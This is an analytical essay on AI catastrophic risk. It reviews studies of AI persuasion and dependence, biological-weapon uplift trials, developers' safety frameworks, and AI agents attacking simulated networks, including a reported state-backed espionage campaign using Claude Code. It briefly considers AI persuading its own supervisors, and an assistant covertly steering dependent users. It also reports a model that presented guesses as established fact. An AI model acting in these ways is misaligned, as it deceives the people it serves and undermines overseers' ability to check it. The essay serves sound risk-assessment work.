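A nine-point shift in opinion means little without knowing how far a skilled person could shift it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with three groups of people who could win up to £1,000 for persuading well. The first group had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second, competitive debaters including four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The third worked for a fundraising firm, and half of them had held more than about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

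| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but produced no statistically significant improvement.

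When the researchers slowed the AI models to the coached debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, the models lost their lead but were still as persuasive as the debaters, who were some of the best in the world. At full speed, the models wrote almost 300 words per message nearly instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Their advantage therefore seems to come from speed and volume rather than a deeper understanding of people, and it might be smaller in speech, where nobody can deliver words that fast. The rules also held the human persuaders back a little, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

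### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. Its 14,779 participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address after talking to a model. Conversations that promoted the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

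The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. A moderate link is still possible with so few versions, particularly as the eight hardly differed in the signatures they won. But the version told to give facts about the issue, which was among the best at changing opinions, was the worst of the eight at getting people to sign.

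Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The simple model above is therefore wrong about action, because a campaign can get people to act without changing their minds. A test that measures only opinions would miss this effect. For a group that wants to cause trouble, finding sympathisers and getting them to act may be easier than making converts.

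AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected more than £800,000. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a fundraiser.

Results from one subject or country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and compared its effects with those of cards that people read on their own. The model changed some behaviour in the tests on public policy and finance, such as willingness to sign a petition or invest a small bonus. In the health test, it changed some people's preferences but had no clear effect on behaviour. Participants in India responded differently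 from those in the other two countries on almost every measure.

The same researchers also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. When the topic was public policy, telling Gemini to use these tactics raised the share of its replies containing at least one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more successful at influencing people. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much influence a model has.

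### A slight shift in many people

Most of a conversation's persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of it remained after one month. In the comparison with human experts, the researchers contacted participants again, in most cases about ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation study, when participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

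Reach is probably a tighter limit. The researchers paid participants, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. Suppose a campaign persuades 1% of a country's 30 million voters to have such a conversation. If each moves by 12.9 points, the average across all voters moves by 0.13 points, of which about 0.02 remain ten months later. A model twice as persuasive would double these figures, but so would finding another 300,000 willing people. Cheap labour alone doesn't solve this problem, since about 35 full-time workers could hold 300,000 conversations of 14 minutes in a year.

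A shift this small could still decide a very close vote. But if opponents also use AI, much of the effect would cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that power might pass to the companies that supply both sides, since a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. This could damage a democracy, but it would take many such votes, and probably years, to amount to a catastrophe.

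### One person and an extreme act

A dangerous plan may need only one person, such as a technician with a key to a laboratory or an engineer who can approve a change to a security system. Average effects on a crowd are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade that person. An average shift of 13 points doesn't show how far the most easily influenced person moved or whether anyone would commit a crime. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas helping to release a pathogen could send someone to prison and violate their deepest beliefs. Some targets are also trained to refuse.

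In other ways, the task is easier than the experiments suggest. A persuader can choose whom to approach, study them for months, pretend to be someone they trust, and add bribes or threats. The act also doesn't have to look extreme to the person who does it. A technician may send a dangerous shipment because they believe it is routine.

Choosing whom to approach could greatly improve a persuader's chance of finding a helper. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to a dangerous request, and one in 100 of those who refuse would report it. A persuader who approaches people at random has about a 1% chance of finding a helper before someone reports the attempt. If the persuader approaches only people from a group in which one in 50 would agree, the chance is about 67%. Personal information added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect of the average political conversation, but it could matter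 far more for finding people likely to agree.

Researchers can't test the extreme case directly. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they used invented charities, investment funds and food supplements and explained the deception afterwards. Simulated people are an imperfect substitute, since Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people in the same study. Researchers could instead raise the stakes gradually. Many companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails, and a similar exercise could test whether an AI can talk employees into breaking a minor security rule, though breaking such a rule is still far from committing an atrocity.

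### Long relationships and dependence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations between strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or strengthen its influence. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a system may not need to find an audience.

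If the effects of repeated conversations add up, the total depends heavily on how often they happen. As a rough calculation, if each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of any effect remains after a month, the total just after each conversation would settle at about 17 points with one conversation a month, about 49 with one a week, and more than 300 with one a day. The scale ends at 100, so the gains from repetition must shrink at some point, but nobody has measured where.

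An AI could influence people who depend on it without making any argument. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years to choose doctors, draft letters and settle family quarrels may do what it suggests, particularly if they have lost the habit of checking. The assistant could steer them by leaving options out, and no single answer would look like manipulation. If the developer or an attacker changed the model behind the assistant, the person would trust the new model as they had the old one. Long-term dependence may be the most important gap in the research on persuasion, because a person who has trusted a system for years is a more promising target than a stranger who talks to it for 14 minutes.

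### Opposite decisions at OpenAI and Google

The first version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), tracked persuasion as a danger. The most serious level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version that tracks three areas of ability and leaves out persuasion.

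OpenAI's updated framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

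Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticised this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to provide much of the answer to persuasion, but he didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking a model that could get almost anyone to act against their interests.

Google made the opposite choice five months later, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it would probably cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) explained that, as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that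 nobody can misuse it to manipulate them.

The companies disagree less about the danger than their decisions suggest. Google also expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, and it cites both as reasons not to require very costly security for such models. OpenAI's criteria suit the slow shifts in public opinion that experiments have measured, but they are a weaker reason to ignore targeted persuasion, which could do harm in an afternoon. Google at least has a way to record a warning sign, although its published tests with human participants involve low stakes and would probably not detect a model that could talk one person into an extreme act.

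Both positions were still in place in the autumn of 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation and tests by outside groups. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to concerns about hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

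### Could persuasion alone cause a catastrophe?

Persuasion mainly provides access, so the damage it can do depends on what the persuaded people control. A technician persuaded to open a laboratory gives an attacker materials, but the attacker still needs to know how to use them. Someone with both the materials and the skill could do great harm without further help, but very few such people exist. Institutions also often require several of them to agree, so an AI would have to persuade them all.

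There are two exceptions. A national leader who already commands an army or nuclear weapons could start a catastrophic war on an AI's bad advice, without the AI doing anything else. Widespread dependence on AI could also lead people to hand over decisions to it gradually and permanently.

The risk that AI systems could persuade their own supervisors is a more immediate concern. Supervisors read what these systems write, and text is the medium in which AI has beaten expert persuaders. Participants in the experiments were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. But supervisors have better defences than someone in a 14-minute chat, because they can check the system's claims against its activity logs, ask a colleague, or refuse to discuss the matter with the system.

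## Expert help with biological and chemical weapons

An attacker with access to a laboratory also needs expertise, which an AI system might supply. The risk depends on the system's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what the attacker could do without it. Uplift could make harm more likely by enabling more people to make weapons that others have already made, or more severe by helping a capable group create a weapon more destructive than any that exists.

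Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a weapons threshold for each of these cases. The novice threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The specialist threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic assumes that well-funded groups can already make known weapons, so it considers how AI could help these groups only with new ones. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that making a task much easier matters even if a group could have managed it anyway.

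Anthropic gives priority to biological weapons that could start a pandemic. In its February 2026 risk report, it explained that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving the authorities chances to catch them. An infectious disease can spread on its own. The company cited estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. If AI added a 1% yearly chance of another such event, the expected loss of output would be about $138 billion a year.

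### Questions and expert reviewers

The cheapest way to test a model is to have it answer questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to solve practical laboratory problems, often with images. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 48.3%, and Anthropic reported that every model it tested beat the experts.

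Other question-based tests are further from real laboratory work. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, models have to find errors that the test's writers added to published instructions. Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that an attacker could look up the correct version.

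Expert red-teaming is closer to the real task. Specialists play an attacker in long conversations with a model, usually a version without safeguards, and judge how much it helps. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. They concluded that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon but still made critical errors that would stop many attackers.

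Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model from 2026. Experts rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few people in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4.

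The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and presented guesses as established figures. It tended to dismiss practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Experts caught more of these errors, so a novice may get less from the model than an expert's rating suggests.

A separate exercise tested whether AI could make up for a lack of specialists. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and help from an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The result suggests that AI can replace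 a good deal of specialist knowledge in written planning, though five teams are too few to measure the remaining gap between specialists and generalists, and planning a defence is not the same as developing a weapon.

### Trials with novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly only by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Three trials did this with models from around mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Anthropic asked participants to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site in which novices did laboratory work.

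| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Performance with AI, relative to the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and doing computer tasks | 57 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
| Writing a plan | Groups of 8 to 10 | 2 days | 2.5 times the score |
| Doing laboratory work | 153 | 39 sessions of 4 hours | An estimated 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task (95% interval 0.7 to 2.6) |

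The gain shrank as the tasks came closer to making something. The ratios are only roughly comparable because they measure different things (accuracy, plan quality and task success), but the difference between the first and third trials is large for models of the same generation.

Zhang and colleagues gave four of their tests to experts as well as novices. On three of them, novices with AI outscored experts without it. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so part of the novices' lead may have come from having more time. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices failed to get the models' best answers or didn't recognise them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

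In the planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same month, scored 42%. Every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures. Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, as a sign that a model needed stronger safeguards. That score is within Opus 4's margin of error, and the trial had too few participants to show whether the model had reached it. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives the group sizes. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6 because it was already applying the stronger safeguards to models that capable.

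Active Site's trial is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and turned off the models' safety filters for the group with AI.

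Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI helped with growing cells: 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they finished about six days sooner on average. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. A larger share of the people with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

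These results make a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they do not rule out a dangerous one. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters and biology experts had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, so its uplift could be considerably larger.

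### Hands-on skill, materials and equipment

Biologists learn some of their skills through practice and find them hard to put into words. Many sceptics think novices who lack this tacit knowledge will be unable to make weapons, even if AI answers all their questions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult laboratory work, although skill at making explosives may not carry over to biology.

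Active Site's results support both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to depend heavily on learning from a mentor, but more than half of the novices did so with only the internet. Still, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with free access to a fully equipped laboratory.

AI could reduce the need for tacit knowledge by helping people work out why an experiment failed. A novice can send a model a photograph and ask what went wrong, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models answer such questions. But in Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never sent an image, and those who sent more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Better training or software might change this. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which could show people what to do as they work.

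Automated laboratories could reduce the need for manual skill, because machines would do the measuring and mixing. The trial did not test AI connected to such equipment. An attacker would still need to obtain the materials, and one who used a commercial laboratory would have to send the work to a company that could check it. An organisation with its own machines would avoid this check, so automation may help well-funded groups more than lone novices.

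The trial also left out the difficulty of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say the necessary facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. People more worried about AI reply that many scientists already have access to suitable facilities, and that AI might remove the main obstacle these scientists face.

### Do developers' tests measure weapons risk?

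Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Multiple-choice tests and similar question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published biology tests from four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

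They made three main criticisms. First, models had already reached nearly perfect scores on most of the public question sets. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret, because answering questions is so different from running a long laboratory project. Second, companies published too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge them. In Anthropic's planning trial, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people with only the internet, which would be 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme, so readers couldn't tell whether such a score was possible. Third, the tests hardly covered hands-on skill or access to a laboratory.

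*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had made a similar criticism the year before and called for more precise accounts of how AI would increase physical harm, and for realistic tests with clear controls.

SecureBio, which develops several of these tests, agreed in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that uplift studies on biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but it also gave tests of models an important role. The practical reason to use tests of models is that they are faster. A company can run a question test on every new model, while Active Site's trial took eight weeks of daily work and its results appeared six months later, when newer models were already in use.

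Ho and Berg also accepted several arguments against the sceptics. Experts on synthetic viruses do not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than the other obstacles. Laboratory trials can exaggerate uplift by providing equipment that an attacker would lack, or underestimate it because attackers may have more time and stronger motivation than paid volunteers. Since the tests could not rule out a serious danger, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

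That reasoning supports caution, but it also shows that the question tests are now of little use. They were most useful when models failed them. Leading models now outscore experts, so another high score provides almost no information about whether novices could make a weapon. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the physical work.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk that remains from chemical and biological weapons with its safeguards in place as low but not negligible, according to Mowshowitz. In February, the company had called the risk "very low".

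Anthropic has since decided that "low" would have been the right rating in February too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap in safeguards that the earlier report missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

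Anthropic treats its leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached the novice threshold, although it is not certain that they have. It has concluded that neither of these two models reaches the specialist threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

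That admission matters because Anthropic has changed the definition. The Next Web reports that the specialist threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, a standard Mythos 5 might have met. Replacing a world-class specialist is harder than helping a team that lacks one. Mowshowitz considers the new wording reasonable for the main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways AI could contribute to new weapons.

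*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the specialist threshold. The reviewers objected that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. They also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one test of biological design, so the test may have underestimated the model's abilities.

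For new weapons, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic roughly estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade would follow if there were ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers even the top of the range too low, partly because accidental releases have happened before.

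The risk also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, giving its filters many chances to interrupt the project. Mowshowitz replies that someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might need only one answer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, its 2026 model for general release, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

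Some people have already tried to misuse weaker models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved its Fable or Mythos models.

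## Computer attack and the pace of defence

An AI agent can attempt every stage of a computer attack without a laboratory or materials. But defenders can also use AI, and can repair the flaws attackers rely on. The amount of harm depends largely on which side works faster.

### The most expensive stages of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to be demanding. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks and chose seven common types of attack to track.

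To find the hardest stages of an attack, ten of Google's specialists in attack methods estimated what a typical Google security expert, working without AI, would need in order to repeat 13 especially damaging attacks from 2010 onwards.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the software for the attack | 36% |
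| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% |

If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were free too, it would pay for 2.2 times as many. An agent that did every stage at a tenth of the cost would allow ten times as many. A system that can carry out a whole attack therefore matters much more than a tool for one stage, unless that stage is the attacker's bottleneck.

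The specialists looked only at attacks that succeeded, so a stage at which most attackers get caught could look easy in the table. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often left out the skills of avoiding detection and keeping access.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests these skills together on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's first two ranges, a company network that takes 32 steps to capture and an industrial control system that takes seven. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, multiplying the computing power used in an attempt by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

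In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to capture the company network, The Last Ones, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model captured the network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

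AISI also measures time horizons for narrower hacking tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could finish 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, in every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell how far the model's ability extended.

AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, ready by the autumn. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models captured the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

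| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted way in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Inside the network | No login details, but more internal access than AISI intended |
| Defences | Weak | Weak | Strong automated controls, but nobody responding |
| Result | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). At the $500,000 annual salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of an expert's time. The models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

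Unlike a real company's network, Zero Energy has no cloud services or ordinary users, and AISI had to switch off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models roughly the position of an attacker who had already broken in. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI also removed the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same help from the released versions.

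The range's lack of a security team probably matters most. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour. GPT-6.2 Astra would then have about a 45% chance of finishing a 15.4-hour attack unnoticed, while GPT-6 Astra would have about an 11% chance over 42.6 hours. So two models that both score 100% on the range could differ fourfold in their chance of finishing unnoticed on a monitored network. The models might be slower if they had to hide, or faster with better tools. AISI describes its results as a lower bound.

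The best models still fail the hardest tests. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI's frontier safety framework has a threshold for hacking, which some others lack. Its highest level, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at this level, and AISI considers the Zero Energy result consistent with that rating.

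### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Attackers were using AI agents on real networks well before models could defeat Zero Energy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a campaign against about 30 organisations to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

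The group relied mostly on publicly available tools. The amount of work that a few people could direct seems to have been new, as Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, and worked on different targets at once. But Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed the campaign.

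Some security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers, and thought existing defences would probably detect the tools. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first described thousands of requests *per second*. The 80–90% figure came only from the company and measures how much of the work the AI did, not how important that work was. If people made the few decisions on which success depended, the campaign was less autonomous than the figure suggests.

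Even if every detail is right, we can't tell from this case how much AI helped the group, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group could have entered without it. The case does make it more plausible that AI increased the number of attempts than that it improved their quality.

Later attacks mostly fit this pattern. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new.

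There is at least one possible exception. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026) describes an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw widely, using code that Google believes AI developed. Google may have stopped the attack before it began. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google's evidence of AI involvement included over-explained code and an invented severity rating. These signs suggest that AI wrote the code, but they are weaker evidence that AI found the flaw.

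### More known flaws, and a backlog of repairs

AI has made it much easier to find mistakes in software. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. It puts the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

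A steady share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, those totals imply about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 flaws both disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Record (Greig, 2026). At that rate, the full-year count for 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than in 2025.

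Neither count measures the danger of catastrophe very well. Most flaws affect little-used programs or give an attacker little control, while one serious flaw in software that runs on millions of machines could do more damage than thousands of minor ones. The counts also leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it. AI has made repairs faster too. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

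Where repair is still slower than detection, unfixed flaws pile up. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month and AI reports 300, the backlog grows by 200 a month. Doubling the reports would make it grow by 500 a month, unless AI also helped to write and test the patches. Meanwhile, anyone with a similar model might find the same flaws.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers using serious flaws soon after disclosure, rather than to a large number of previously unknown ones. A patch benefits people who install it quickly but can leave those who wait in more danger than before.

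### When AI helps defenders more than attackers

Software makers have some strong advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Organisations can also let AI inspect their systems from the inside. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

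*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, by Google Cloud's Francis deSouza (2026), predicts that developers will eventually build AI models' ability to find vulnerabilities into ordinary programming, making code harder to exploit than ever. But the transition creates "a critical window of risk" because attackers can use the same models on software already installed.

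Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's server. A hospital that let an agent change its systems without approval might shut down a ward, so its staff have to test and agree on each change first.

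Attackers may also need only one flaw that defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its maker finds and fixes 90 of them. If an attacker's AI would have found a random ten of the original 100, there is still a 67% chance that at least one of those ten is unfixed. If the maker fixes 99, the chance falls to 10%. Defensive searching therefore helps most when it is nearly complete, which is more realistic for a small, well-tested component than for a company with decades of old software. Other layers of defence also help, since one flaw seldom gives an attacker control of a whole network.

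### A head start for defenders

AI companies can give defenders time by restricting a model before less careful users obtain a similar one. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol while delaying the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

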